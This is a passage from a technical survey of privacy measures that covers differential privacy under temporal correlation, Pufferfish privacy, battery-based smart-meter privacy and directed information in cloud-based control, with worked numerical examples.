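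Ordinary advanced composition requires the analyst to fix all the ε values in advance. In practice, people want to use a larger ε for a query when early results are unclear. Rogers and colleagues addressed this in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016). A privacy filter is a rule that stops the releases before their total privacy loss exceeds a preset budget, even if the analyst chooses each ε after seeing earlier outputs. A privacy odometer has no preset budget and keeps a running upper bound on the loss.

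Under basic composition a filter costs nothing, as *DDUO* (2021) notes: it adds up the parameters and halts before the sum passes the limit. Early filters for advanced composition had worse constants. Whitehouse and colleagues removed that penalty with a filter that allows another release only if, counting that release,

√(2·ln(1/δ)·Σε²) + ½Σε² ≤ ε_total.

The sum of the squared ε values therefore determines how much of the budget the analyst has used. A budget of 20.2 at δ = 10⁻⁵ allows a sum of 10, which is 1,000 releases at ε = 0.1. After 500 of them, half of that sum is left, enough for 2,000 releases at ε = 0.05 or five at ε = 1. Odometers still give slightly looser bounds, and Rogers and colleagues prove that some of this looseness is unavoidable when there is no fixed target.

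A filter guarantees that the total loss stays within the budget by ending the reports, which is a problem for a service meant to run indefinitely. Running totals, such as the number of infections so far, make the problem worse because one person's record affects every later figure, so even event-level loss accumulates. *A Simple Black-Box Framework for Differentially Private Continual Release on Data Streams* (2026) stresses that DP in this setting covers the joint distribution of all the outputs, and that naive composition can make the loss grow polynomially with the length of the stream. The usual remedy is to add noise to subtotals over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on, and to build each published total from those subtotals. Over 1,000 days, a record then enters at most ten subtotals instead of up to 1,000 totals.

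### When one hour predicts the next

Most personal data lie somewhere between a bit that never changes and a new coin flip each day. In *Quantifying Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations*, Cao, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2016) consider a server that repeatedly publishes the number of people at each location. If the server publishes hourly, adding Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to each count gives ε-DP for that hour, because moving one person changes two counts by one each.

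If the road from one location leads only to another, anyone at the first is at the second an hour later. Two releases then carry information about the same fact, and the privacy guarantee for that hour weakens to 2ε. In a traffic jam where nobody moves for T hours, the server publishes the same counts T times with fresh noise each time, and the guarantee weakens to Tε.

For cases in between, Cao and colleagues assume an observer who knows where everyone else is and how likely the target is to move between any two places. They model the target's movements as a Markov chain, in which the next location depends only on the present one. The leakage about hour t is the largest possible log-ratio between the probability of the whole series of releases if the target was at one location at that hour and its probability if the target was at another.

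In the longer version, *Quantifying Differential Privacy in Continuous Data Release under Temporal Correlations* (2017), they calculate this in two passes. Backward leakage B_t comes from releases up to hour t, and forward leakage F_t from releases at hour t and later:

B_t = L(B_{t−1}) + ε_t, starting from B₁ = ε₁,

F_t = L′(F_{t+1}) + ε_t, starting from F_T = ε_T at the last hour.

The leakage about hour t is B_t + F_t − ε_t, because both passes include the release at hour t. The function L determines how much of the leakage about the previous hour carries over to this one:

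L(α) = max ln [ (q(e^α − 1) + 1) / (d(e^α − 1) + 1) ].

The values q and d depend on two places where the target might be now and a set of places where it might have been an hour ago. If the target is now in the first place, q is the probability that it came from that set, and d is the same probability if it is now in the second. The maximum is over every choice of the two places and the set. L′ is the same function with probabilities for the next hour instead of the previous one.

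With no correlation, q always equals d, so L is zero and the leakage about each hour is only that hour's ε. With perfect correlation, some choice gives q = 1 and d = 0, so L(α) = α and all the leakage carries over. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 then leak a total of 1.0 about each hour's data. The health app's drinking and diabetes questions match these two extremes.

For a middle case, suppose there are two locations and the target stays put each hour with probability 0.8. The largest L has q = 0.8 and d = 0.2. At ε = 0.1, backward and forward leakage each rise toward a limit of 0.249, and the total approaches 0.40. So a system designed to provide 0.1 for each hour actually provides about 0.40. To keep the total within 1 over a long series, the server would have to run each release at about ε = 0.26, with nearly four times the noise it would need if the hours were independent. For a series of known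 length, Cao and colleagues also give a schedule that adds less noise to the first and last releases, with ε = 0.63 for those two and 0.26 for the rest.

Forward leakage means that later releases can weaken a privacy guarantee about a past hour. For example, the release at one o'clock is also evidence about noon, so the leakage figure calculated at noon can still rise.

Leakage can grow without limit. In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, someone now in the second place has certainly been there all along, while someone now in the first place was also there an hour ago with probability 0.8. At ε = 0.1, backward leakage reaches 0.50 after ten releases and never passes 0.65. If ε is above ln(1/0.8), or 0.223, backward leakage keeps growing without limit. The probability that someone now in the first place has been there throughout shrinks by a factor of 0.8 every hour, but each release can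 favour that history by a factor of e^ε. When e^ε exceeds 1/0.8, the evidence for that history can grow faster than its probability shrinks.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on synthetic movement patterns with 50 or 200 locations. They started with people who never move, then blended in random movement using a parameter s, where a smaller s means stronger correlation. At s = 0.005, backward leakage rose for about eight releases at ε = 1 and for about 80 at ε = 0.1. They conclude that under strong correlation a small ε mostly delays the leakage, which in the long run is not much lower at ε = 0.1 than at ε = 1.

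That conclusion holds only if the correlation is stronger than in the settings the paper describes. With 50 locations and s = 0.005, people stay put 80.4% of the time, and the paper's formula gives ceilings of 5.7 at ε = 1 and 0.63 at ε = 0.1, a ninefold difference. If people stay put 98% of the time, the ceilings are 8.3 and 5.3, and the conclusion is much closer to true. As in the two-place example, the result depends on whether e^ε times the probability of staying exceeds one.

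Correlation between hours doesn't affect user-level protection. T releases at ε each give a guarantee of Tε for the person's whole history, because user-level protection already allows every hour to change at once. An intermediate option, w-event privacy, protects any w consecutive hours and gives a guarantee of wε when the data are independent. When the data are correlated, it needs the same kind of correction as event-level DP.

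All the correlated records here are the target's own, so DP cannot be defended on the grounds that it need not prevent inferences from other people's data. Cao and colleagues make a similar point and think event-level DP is poorly suited to protecting a person, though they accept that w-event privacy may be the only alternative when the stream is endless.

MI also registers the correlation, but its totals move differently. Return to the app at ε = 1. As the daily answers become more alike, the leak about any one evening rises from 0.111 nats towards 0.683, while the leak about the whole month falls from 3.33 nats towards the same 0.683. Whether correlation helps or harms privacy on this measure depends on whether the secret is an evening or the month. (If the reports influenced later answers, directed information would be the more suitable measure.)

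*Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025) extends the analysis to several sequences that influence one another, such as readings from linked sensors, and reports that stronger coupling between sequences can reduce worst-case leakage. This is plausible if a sequence that follows its neighbours more closely depends less on its own past. But the result comes from an upper bound that the paper describes as loose, so stronger coupling may lower the bound more than it lowers the actual leakage.

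### Putting the prior into the definition

Pufferfish privacy, which Kifer and Machanavajjhala introduced in 2012, builds the correlation into the guarantee. It has three ingredients: a list of secrets, a list of pairs of secrets that the observer should not be able to tell apart, and a set Θ of plausible priors for the data. A mechanism M satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if, for every listed pair s and s′, every prior θ in Θ that gives both a positive probability, and every output w,

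Pr[M(X) = w | s, θ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X) = w | s′, θ].

The definition has the same form as DP, but the probability is taken over the data as well as the mechanism's noise. The observer's odds between s and s′ can change by a factor of at most e^ε. If the secrets are individual records and Θ contains every prior under which records are independent, the definition reduces to ordinary DP.

When the secret is one evening's answer and the only prior is the true pattern of answers, the health app has a Pufferfish ε of 30 for diabetes and 1 for drinking. If each answer repeats the previous day's with probability 0.8, ε is about 3.0 for an evening in the middle of a long study. Pufferfish gives a sensible ε in all three cases, which neither event-level nor user-level DP does. It also limits MI about the protected secret to ε·tanh(ε/2) nats, by the same argument as for DP.

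Song, Wang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data*, apply Pufferfish privacy to a fitness tracker. They want to publish how much time one person spent on each activity over a week without revealing what that person was doing at 10:30 on a particular morning. Event-level DP would add noise of about 1/ε to each total, which is too little to hide an activity that lasted for many readings. Protecting all T readings as one group would add noise of about T/ε, and T is 10,080 for a week of readings taken every minute. Their Pufferfish mechanism models the activities as a Markov chain and adds noise of roughly the chain's mixing time divided by ε. The mixing time is the number of readings it takes for the current activity to become nearly independent of the starting one, and it is far less than T for someone who changes activity often.

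The first drawback is that someone must choose Θ. If Θ is too narrow, a real observer may hold a belief outside it, and if it contains every possible prior, no useful release is possible. Song and colleagues show that for an observer whose belief lies outside Θ, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + 2Δ, where Δ is the logarithm of the largest factor by which that belief and the nearest prior in Θ differ in the probability of any dataset given the secret. This bound is reassuring for small datasets, but errors multiply over a long series. A 2% error in each of 29 daily transitions can compound to a factor of 1.78 and add 1.15 to ε.

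The second cost is that composition can fail completely. Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, construct a mechanism that leaks nothing about any listed secret when it runs once but usually reveals everything within a few runs. In its smallest version, the data are three fair coin flips, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and each flip is a secret. Half the time, the mechanism publishes whether x₂ matches x₁ and whether x₃ matches x₁. Otherwise, it publishes whether the number of heads is odd or even. Neither output changes the odds on any single flip, so the Pufferfish ε is zero. Anyone who sees both kinds of output can work out all three flips, which takes three runs on average.

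The other measures detect the leak if they cover enough of the flips or runs. No finite ε satisfies DP here, because changing one flip makes some outputs impossible. After one run, MI about x₁ alone is zero, but MI about all three flips together is 1.04 nats. The chain rule also includes the 0.347 nats that the second run reveals about x₁ to someone who remembers the first.

Adding more priors near the original one does not solve the problem. Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish losses add up the way DP losses do only if the mechanisms also satisfy further inequalities. These inequalities survive post-processing only if they have the form of DP inequalities. So a designer who wants both the Pufferfish interpretation and losses that add up reliably has to start from a DP mechanism.

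They also show how to convert an ε-DP guarantee into a Pufferfish guarantee. Suppose an observer sees every entry exactly except the b entries most closely tied to the secret, which include the secret itself. Let a(b) be the largest log-ratio by which the visible entries could favour one secret over another. A mechanism that satisfies ε-DP for each entry then satisfies Pufferfish privacy with parameter bε + a(b), with b chosen to minimise this sum.

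For the two-location chain with a 0.8 chance of staying and hourly releases at ε = 0.1, the best b is nine, which gives a sum of 0.9 + 0.31 = 1.21. This is about three times the 0.40 that Cao and colleagues' recursion gives. The bound is looser because the conversion is more general. It covers any mechanism that is differentially private for each entry and does not require a separate release for each hour. The correlation term a(b) counts only once, however many releases there are, so a second full set of hourly releases on the same data would raise the total to at most 1.88 rather than double it to 2.42.

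Bai and colleagues tried this on Foursquare check-ins from 77 countries, aiming to find the three most visited kinds of place in each. They fitted a Markov chain to 400 days of data and tested on the next 100. At a Pufferfish ε of 1, their method identified the top category correctly 88.5% of the time, compared with 46.4% for the mechanism of Song and colleagues. Most of the gain comes from the fact that their method can use a DP mechanism designed for picking top items, whereas the older one adds Laplace noise to every count.

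They then allowed for a 20% error in the prior's probabilities. Accuracy fell only to 81.8% at ε = 1, but at ε = 0.5 it fell from 79.0% to 42.4%. The allowance adds ln(1.2/0.8), or 0.41, to the correlation term, which uses up most of a budget of 0.5. *Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) finds that one existing general method adds more noise than the definition requires. Better mechanisms may therefore recover some accuracy, but they cannot eliminate the loss caused by uncertainty about the prior.

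## A household battery that hides electricity use

A household can use a battery as a source of noise to hide its electricity use. The battery can store and release only a limited amount of energy, whereas the health app's software can flip any answer as often as the designer likes.

A smart meter records how much electricity a home draws from the grid and reports it to the utility, every 30 minutes in the UK and every 15 in Texas. Someone who analyzes these readings can work out when people are at home, which appliances they run and even which television channel they watch. If the home has a battery, a controller can charge it at some times and run appliances from it at others, so that the readings differ from the home's actual use.

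A battery hides electricity use by changing what the home draws from the grid, so the meter readings stay accurate. Adding noise to the reported readings would be cheaper, but *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (Giaconi, Gündüz and Poor, 2017) gives two reasons not to. The grid operator or a burglar can put a separate sensor on the line, which the noise wouldn't affect, and false reports make it harder to respond to outages and energy theft.

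### The least a battery can leak

Li, Khisti and Mahajan (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy for Smart Metering Systems with a Rechargeable Battery*, look for the policy with the lowest leakage rate. At step t the home demands X_t units of energy, the meter reads Y_t, and the battery starts with charge S_t. The battery loses nothing, so

S_{t+1} = S_t + Y_t − X_t.

This is the conservation equation. The charge must stay between zero and the battery's capacity, which limits the readings that are possible at each step. The policy picks one of them, usually at random. The secret is the whole series of demands together with the initial charge, so the leakage rate over T steps is

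(1/T) · I(X_1,…,X_T, S_1; Y_1,…,Y_T).

The prior is a Markov chain for demand, and the observer knows both the chain and the policy.

A policy could depend on everything that has happened so far, which leaves far too many policies to search. Li and colleagues prove that the controller loses nothing if it forgets past demand and past charge and uses only the current ones and the earlier readings. The total leak then splits into one term per step. They also prove that the earlier readings matter only through the observer's belief π, which is the probability of each combination of current demand and charge given those readings. The problem becomes a dynamic program, which works backwards from the last step:

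V_t(π) = min_a { I(a; π) + E[V_{t+1}(π′)] }.

Here a is the rule for one step, which gives the probability of each reading for every demand and charge. I(a; π) is how much the reading reveals immediately, π′ is the observer's updated belief, and V_t is the least total leakage from step t onwards. The controller therefore has to weigh what a reading reveals now against how much it will help the observer later.

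When demand is independent from step to step, the program has an exact solution. The lowest possible leakage rate is

J* = min_θ [ H(S − X) − H(S) ],

where X has the distribution of demand and S is an independent charge with distribution θ. The best policy looks only at the difference between the real charge and the real demand, and draws a made-up demand and charge with the same difference. The made-up demand becomes the reading, and by the conservation equation the made-up charge becomes the real charge at the next step. The readings then have the same distribution as ordinary demand. They also say nothing about the current charge, so the observer's belief never changes.

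In the smallest example, demand, reading and charge are each 0 or 1, and demand is a fair coin flip at every step. A policy that keeps the reading equal to demand leaks 1 bit per step. A policy that draws a unit whenever the battery is empty and nothing whenever it is full also leaks 1 bit per step in the long run. Its readings don't depend on the current demand, but each one reveals the charge, and two successive charges reveal the demand between them.

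The best policy makes some readings random. If the battery is empty and demand is 1, the home must draw a unit, and if the battery is full and demand is 0, it cannot draw one. In the other two cases, the controller flips a fair coin to decide whether to draw. Each reading has 1 bit of entropy, but half the time that bit comes from the coin, so the leak is 0.5 bits per step. Li and colleagues prove that no policy can leak less without knowing future demand.

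A home with a larger battery leaks less information about its electricity use. If a home has six identical appliances, each on half the time, its demand has 2.33 bits of entropy per step. A battery that can run five of them for one step cuts the leak to 0.46 bits, and one that can run all six cuts it to 0.38.

### Why the best policy fails differential privacy

Taken alone, each reading of the one-unit battery looks like randomised response. If the charge is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a reading matches demand with probability 3/4, as in the coin-flipping survey, and so satisfies DP with ε of about 1.10. Unlike the survey's independent errors, however, the battery's errors depend on one another, because the battery must recharge after supplying energy. The battery leaks 0.5 bits per step, whereas independent errors at the same rate would leak 0.19.

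Two readings are enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the battery is equally likely to start full or empty. The demands (1,1) and (0,1) are neighbours under event-level DP because they differ in one step. Readings of (0,0) are impossible under (1,1), because the battery would have to supply two units and holds at most one. Under (0,1) they occur if the battery starts full and the controller's coin flip gives 0 at the second step. Each has probability 1/2, so the readings occur with probability 1/4. The controller therefore cannot satisfy (ε, δ)-DP for any finite ε unless δ is at least 1/4.

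Over a longer period, δ has to be much larger. Suppose the home demands one unit in each of ten steps, then either 1 or 0 in the step to be kept private, and then nothing for ten steps. By the private step, the battery is almost certainly empty. If demand is then 1, the home must draw a unit, and the battery will almost certainly draw another to recharge during the idle steps. If demand is 0, the home can draw at most one unit across the private and idle steps. The home can therefore draw two units only if private demand was 1, in which case it does so with probability 0.9985, so δ must be at least 0.9985 for this pair of neighbours.

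This case contributes almost nothing to the average of 0.5 bits, because coin-flip demand produces a given pattern of 20 steps only about once in a million times. In a real home, though, a busy evening followed by an idle night is common.

No policy can avoid the problem entirely. Adding up the conservation equation over T steps gives

ΣX_t = ΣY_t + S_1 − S_{T+1},

so the utility always knows cumulative demand to within one unit of the total reading, however long the home runs the battery. User-level DP is therefore impossible, since readings can always separate a month of heavy use from a month of light use.

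The same limit applies to event-level DP. After three steps of no demand, the readings total at most 1, and after three steps of full demand, they total at least 2. Three single-step changes turn the first history into the second. If (ε,δ)-DP holds for each change, δ must be at least 1/(1 + e^ε + e^(2ε)), which is 0.09 at ε = 1. This bound holds for every policy, including one that knows all future demand.

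A larger battery loosens the limit because the histories it cannot disguise are more moves apart. For a 13.5 kWh battery, the size of a Tesla Powerwall, in a home that uses up to 2.1 kWh per half hour, they are 13 moves apart. The same argument then requires δ to be at least about 4 × 10⁻⁶ at ε = 1, but still at least 0.04 at ε = 0.1. These lower bounds do not show that any policy achieves such values.

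### Noise within the battery's limits

*Toward Practical Differential Privacy in Smart Grid with Capacity-Limited Rechargeable Batteries* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2015) finds a similar obstacle in how fast a battery can charge. In the paper's experiments, a home uses between 0 and about 6 kW, and its battery can discharge at about 7 kW and charge at 1 kW. A meter reading of −7 kW, meaning the home is exporting power, is possible only if every appliance is off, and a reading of 7 kW only if every appliance is on. Only readings between −1 and 1 kW can occur at every level of use. Zhang and colleagues call this range the legal zone and everything outside it the restricted zone.

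They wrongly claim that if any reading can fall in the restricted zone, δ must be at least 1, which would make DP meaningless. δ only has to cover the probability of the readings that a neighbouring input rules out. Suppose a battery can charge or discharge at up to 10 kW, and compare two levels of use that differ by 1 kW. If the controller picks the rate uniformly at random, one reading in 20 under one level is impossible under the other, so δ = 0.05 is enough even with ε = 0. If it uses Laplace noise with a scale of 1 kW, cut off at 10 kW in either direction, then ε = 1 and δ = 0.00004 are enough. Readings in the restricted zone rule out only pure DP, which requires δ = 0.

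The first scheme keeps every reading in the legal zone. It starts from Laplace noise, removes any value that would push the reading out of the zone, and spreads the removed probability evenly across the zone. Every reading is then possible at every level of use. The published proof reduces δ to zero by using ever smaller sets of readings, which is invalid because δ must cover large sets too. Comparing the probability densities directly still gives a DP guarantee, as long as the battery never fills up or runs out.

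At the paper's setting of ε = 0.1, the Laplace scale for the first house is about 47 kW, while the allowed range is 2 kW wide. The readings are therefore almost uniform between −1 and 1 kW whatever the home is using, and a calculation with these settings shows the density changing by less than 0.1%. This gives excellent privacy, but the home draws almost no power from the grid on average. A home using a steady 1 kW would drain the battery's initial 50 kWh in about two days.

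A second scheme accounts for the battery's finite capacity. It shifts the noise towards charging when the battery is low and towards discharging when it is nearly full, and redraws any value that would take the charge out of range. Since this cannot guarantee DP, Zhang and colleagues define a relaxed version, (λ,ε,δ)-DP, which requires a scheme to satisfy (ε,δ)-DP only with probability λ.

With a 100 kWh battery, λ is about 92%, 62% and 91% in the three houses tested. An earlier scheme that tries to keep the battery half full reaches 48%, 47% and 43%, and another reaches 6%, 5% and 5%. At one reading every 15 minutes, a λ of 92% means about eight unprotected readings a day, and 62% means about 36. These occur when the battery is close to its limits, probably after long stretches of unusually high or low use. The battery cost about $30,000 at the time and is far larger than the home models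 Giaconi and colleagues list, which hold between 2 and 19.4 kWh.

Zhang and colleagues also compare their two schemes with seven others on what they call mutual information, and their charts show the new schemes leaking least in all three houses. However, they plot the largest value over time of log[p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y))], where x is the home's use and y is the reading, or where both are changes since the previous reading. Mutual information is the average of that logarithm. For a single reading of the one-unit battery, the average is 0.19 bits and the maximum is 0.58. The plotted values are therefore closer to a worst case and cannot be compared with the 0.5 bits of Li and colleagues.

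Adding noise to the meter's report avoids all these physical limits, and most work on DP for smart meters takes this approach. *Practical Implications of Implementing Local Differential Privacy for Smart grids* (Hafeez, Rehmani and colleagues, 2025) reviews schemes in which each meter adds noise to its reading before sending it. Laplace noise is unbounded, so a meter may report negative consumption. The noise must also be scaled to the largest possible difference between two readings, which can be 42 kW for a German home with a three-phase supply. At ε = 1, the average error in a reading would then be 42 kW, in homes that mostly use less than 2 kW. The average over 10,000 homes would still be usable, with a typical error of about 0.6 kW.

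Designers often base the noise on the highest reading in their data, which weakens the privacy guarantee. Hafeez and colleagues find that many set ε to 1 without giving a reason and analyse only a single moment. Because privacy losses add up over successive readings, one of the schemes they review needs an ε of 23 to cover a day.

### When the demand model is wrong

The mutual information calculated for a battery depends on the assumed model of demand. The figure of 0.5 bits treats demand as a series of coin flips, but people cook, sleep and go to work at regular times. Testing the same battery policy under different demand models would show how much this assumption matters.

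Arrieta and Esnaola (2017), in *Smart Meter Privacy via the Trapdoor Channel*, point out that a one-unit battery behaves like the "trapdoor channel" from an old problem in information theory. In this channel, a box holds one ball, marked 0 or 1. A sender drops in another, and one of the two falls out. If each ball is equally likely to fall, the box behaves exactly like the best policy of Li and colleagues, with demand as the ball that goes in and the reading as the ball that comes out. The channel's capacity is the highest rate at which a sender could communicate through it, which is the maximum MI per step over all input distributions. For the household, this is the worst leakage rate under any model of demand.

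David Blackwell introduced the channel in 1961, and its exact capacity is still unknown. *Computable Upper Bounds on the Capacity of Finite-State Channels* (Huleihel, Sabag and colleagues, 2019) proves that it is at most 0.585 bits, and the known lower bound is 0.572. *The Asymptotic Capacity of the Grabbag Channel With and Without Feedback* (Chen and Sakai, 2026) cites a numerical upper bound of 0.5765. A wrong demand model can therefore make this policy's leakage rate look too low, but the true rate is at most about 15% higher.

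The share of the secret that leaks can change much more. Suppose demand comes in pairs of steps, each pair being (0,0) or (1,1) with equal probability, and the observer knows the initial charge. Arrieta and Esnaola show that every policy reveals this demand completely. A pair of 1s uses two more units than a pair of 0s, and the battery can make up only one of them, so the observer can always identify the pair from the readings. The observer can then work out the new charge and identify the next pair in the same way. The leakage rate is 0.5 bits per step, the same as for coin-flip demand, but this demand contains only 0.5 bits of information per step.

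In *Universal Mutual Information Privacy Guarantees for Smart Meters*, Arrieta, Esnaola and Effros (2019) give a bound that holds for every model, so the true model need not be known. Like Cuff and Yu, they take the largest MI over all priors, though their observer does not start out knowing the rest of the data. Suppose the battery can hold β units and the home can use at most α units per step. The simplest version of their policy, from the 2017 paper, divides time into blocks of (β + 1)/α steps, rounded down. In each block, the home draws either nothing from the grid at every step or α at every step. At least one of these is possible whatever the charge and the demand. Each block then has two possible sets of meter readings, so it can reveal at most one bit.

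For the one-unit battery, a block lasts two steps and the leakage limit is 0.5 bits per step. Demand in pairs shows that no policy can guarantee a lower rate. The table gives this battery's long-run leakage rates in bits per step.

| Demand model | Copying demand | Coin-flip policy | Block policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair coins | 1 | 0.5 | at most 0.5 |
| Pairs, (0,0) or (1,1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
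| Worst case over all models | 1 | 0.572 to 0.577 | 0.5 |

Under the block policy, the controller has to know at the start of each block whether the battery could supply all the demand during that block. If the forecast is wrong, the controller must break the pattern or cut off the power, and the guarantee no longer covers that block.

Foresight seems to be worth more for large batteries. A natural extension of the coin-flip policy corresponds to a box that retains M balls, dropping one at random after each new ball goes in. Chen and Sakai prove that the worst-case leakage of such a box shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/3). The block policy's limit shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/M. Some other policy without foresight may do better than random draws.

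In physical units, the limit on the total leak is roughly the home's maximum power multiplied by the time and divided by the battery's capacity, so more frequent readings don't raise it. Arrieta and colleagues consider a home with a 4.2 kWh battery, a maximum use of 4.2 kW and half-hourly readings. If each half hour's use is treated as either zero or the maximum, the limit is 16 bits a day, out of a possible 48. If the home keeps its bill as low as possible on a UK tariff with seven hours of cheap electricity, the limit is about 19 bits.

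Knowing a home's average demand lowers the limit further. If the average is a tenth of the maximum, the bound for the one-unit battery falls from 0.5 to 0.23 bits per step. All these limits apply to the total information leaked, so one of the 16 bits could still reveal whether anybody was at home last night.

### Tests against appliance detectors

Recent work has moved from proving bounds to running experiments. *Learning Defensive Policies against Diverse Inference Attacks for Smart Meter Privacy* (Zhang and Mustafa, 2026) trains a controller to make the battery imitate appliances. The controller learns when to charge or discharge the battery to replay one of ten power patterns from real appliances. Its reward depends on how badly a neural network trained on unaltered readings then reconstructs the home's true total use.

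They tested the controller on data from a British house against six programs that infer appliance use and had played no part in its training. With an 8 kWh battery, the controller raised the programs' average error in estimating each appliance's power by 107% and cut their F1 score, which measures how well they detect when an appliance is on, by 79%. A controller trained to reduce MI came fairly close, at 94% and 73%. Battery size mattered more than the choice between these two objectives. With a 2 kWh battery, the new controller raised the error by only 56% and cut the F1 score by only 33%.

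Zhang and Mustafa argue that MI is hard to train on because it does not assign a share of the leak to each action, and the estimators used in its place may not work against new attackers. The dynamic program of Li and colleagues does assign a share to each step, but only when the demand model is known, so the objection is reasonable for a controller that has to learn from data.

However, the experiment does not show that the new controller leaks less information. The six programs had learned from ordinary readings and did not adapt to the battery, whereas mutual information measures leakage to an observer who knows the policy. Zhang and Mustafa leave adaptive attackers to future work. An attacker who trained on the altered readings might learn to recognise the ten patterns and subtract them.

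## A plant controlled from the cloud: leakage through feedback

In cloud-based control, a client owns a machine or process, which control engineers call a plant, and sends sensor readings to a cloud service. The service sends back commands that help determine the plant's next state. The plant might be a car that follows navigation instructions or the heating system of an office building. The cloud operator runs the agreed control program faithfully but also tries to infer the plant's state, so its commands affect the same information it is trying to learn. With a household battery, by contrast, the battery changes what the utility sees, but the utility doesn't affect how much power the household needs.

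Encryption cannot always hide data from the operator. Tanaka, Skoglund and colleagues (2017), in *Directed Information as Privacy Measure in Cloud-based Control*, give the example of an energy store shared by several households, whose operator has to see how much power flows to each home.

### What the cloud learned and what it caused

Suppose a plant has two states, 0 and 1, and always moves to whichever state the cloud commands. The client sends no readings, and the cloud picks each command by flipping a fair coin. The mutual information (MI) between the states and the commands is one bit per step because the commands determine the states, even though the client has disclosed nothing.

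Directed information separates what the cloud learned from what it caused. Let X^t stand for the states X_1,…,X_t, and Y^t for the readings up to step t. The directed information from states to readings over T steps is

I(X^T → Y^T) = Σ_t I(X^t; Y_t | Y^{t−1}), summed from t = 1 to T.

This looks like the chain rule for ordinary MI, except that each term contains only the states so far. In the chain rule, every term contains the whole sequence X^T, including states that come after the reading. Those later states depend on the reading because the command does, so ordinary MI also counts the cloud's influence on the plant. The difference between the two is a second directed information that runs the other way:

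I(X^T; Y^T) = Σ_t I(X^t; Y_t | Y^{t−1}) + Σ_t I(Y^{t−1}; X_t | X^{t−1}).

If commands replace readings in the coin-flipping example, the first sum is zero and the second is one bit per step. For the health app, the second sum is zero because the reports never affect later answers, so directed information equals MI. The backward flow can also carry deliberate messages. *Implicit Communication in Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control Systems* (2025) studies a controller that signals through the plant to a receiver who observes the plant's state.

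The causally conditioned form also takes the cloud's past commands U^{t−1} as known:

I(X^T → Y^T ‖ U^{T−1}) = Σ_t I(X^t; Y_t | Y^{t−1}, U^{t−1}).

If the commands are a fixed function of the readings, knowing the commands gives the cloud no further information about the plant. Knowing them matters when the controller uses its own randomness, because the cloud then has information about the plant that the readings alone do not show.

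### Four postulates and one measure

Tanaka and colleagues derive the causally conditioned form from four postulates:

1. The privacy loss from a release is the average improvement in the observer's best prediction of the secret, scored by some loss function.
2. The loss stays the same if a summary replaces the secret, provided that the summary keeps everything about the secret that bears on the release.
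3. At step t, the states so far are private, while the earlier readings and commands are public.
4. The total loss is the sum of the average losses at each step.

The second postulate is the main restriction on which scores are allowed. Suppose a room is empty with probability 0.4, holds someone asleep with probability 0.3, and holds someone awake with probability 0.3. A reading reveals only whether the room is empty. If the score is the chance of guessing the state correctly, the reading raises it from 0.4 to 0.7, a gain of 0.3. Merging "asleep" and "awake" into "occupied" loses nothing that the reading could reveal, but the chance then rises from 0.6 to 1, a gain of 0.4. This score therefore violates the postulate, whereas MI is 0.673 nats in both cases.

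Tanaka and colleagues build on an earlier theorem that MI is the only measure, apart from the choice of units, that satisfies the first two postulates. The third and fourth postulates require applying MI at each step and adding up the results, which gives causally conditioned directed information.

The theorem applies only to a secret with at least three possible values. With two, there is nothing to merge, and the chance of a correct guess also passes the test. The first postulate also assumes that leakage is measured as an average. Tanaka and colleagues mention an alternative that uses the worst output, but leave open whether it leads to a valid measure. They do not claim that their postulates are the only reasonable ones, and they propose checking them against real privacy attacks. The result is therefore a good reason to prefer directed information to other averages, but not a reason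 to prefer an average to differential privacy (DP).

### A filter for linear plants

The measure becomes practical for a linear plant with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost, a standard problem known as LQG control. The state follows

X_{t+1} = A·X_t + B·U_t + W_t,

where W_t is random disturbance, or process noise, and the cost adds up weighted squares of the states and commands. Tanaka and colleagues place a privacy filter between the sensor and the cloud, and look for the filter and controller that together leak least while keeping the cost below a set limit.

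No design can leak less than the directed information from the states to the commands, because the commands depend on the states only through the readings. The best design reaches this minimum, so the readings reveal nothing about the states beyond what the commands reveal. In this design, the filter sends a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise. The cloud runs a Kalman filter, which keeps the best running estimate of the state from noisy readings, and multiplies the estimate by a fixed gain to get the command.

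The designer first computes the gains, which are the same as without privacy, and then solves a convex optimisation to find how uncertain the cloud should be at each step. This determines the filter's noise. The cloud's uncertainty limits how accurate any of its estimates can be. If its belief about a one-dimensional state is Gaussian with variance v, and the next reading leaks γ nats, no estimate can have a mean squared error below v·e^(−2γ).

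In the paper's numerical example, the cloud guides a client from position 15 to the origin in 40 steps, with process noise of variance 0.3. A cost limit of 24.4 requires a total leak of 71.5 bits. Raising the limit by 29%, to 31.4, cuts the leak by 78%, to 15.4 bits. This is less than 0.4 bits per step, but the client follows its course less accurately.

Stronger protection does not always make the commands more random. *On Policy Stochasticity in Mutual Information Optimal Control of Linear Systems* (2025) adds a penalty to the control cost, based on the mutual information between each command and the current state. As the penalty grows, the total leakage never increases, but the commands may become more or less random. If the penalty is strong enough, the commands do not depend on the state and leak nothing about it.

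### Masks on readings and on commands

Pedram, Tanaka and Hale (2019), in *Bidirectional Information Flow and the Roles of Privacy Masks in Cloud-Based Control*, object to leaving the part that the cloud caused out of the privacy loss. They measure the loss by the ordinary mutual information between the states and the cloud's estimates, and they let the client add noise with two masks. One adds noise of variance n to the readings before they reach the cloud. The other adds noise of variance m, which the cloud does not see, to the commands before the plant applies them.

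For a one-dimensional plant with process noise of variance w and a controller that multiplies each reading by k, the long-run leak per step in nats is

½·ln(1 + Σ/n) + ½·ln(1 + k²n/(m + w)).

Here Σ is the variance of the cloud's error in predicting the next state. The first term is the directed information from the client to the cloud, and the second is the directed information from the cloud to the client.

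The first term is infinite if the readings have no mask, and the second is infinite if the commands have no mask and the plant has no process noise. In the second case, a cloud that knows the initial state can calculate every later state from the commands it sends, even if the client never sends it a useful reading.

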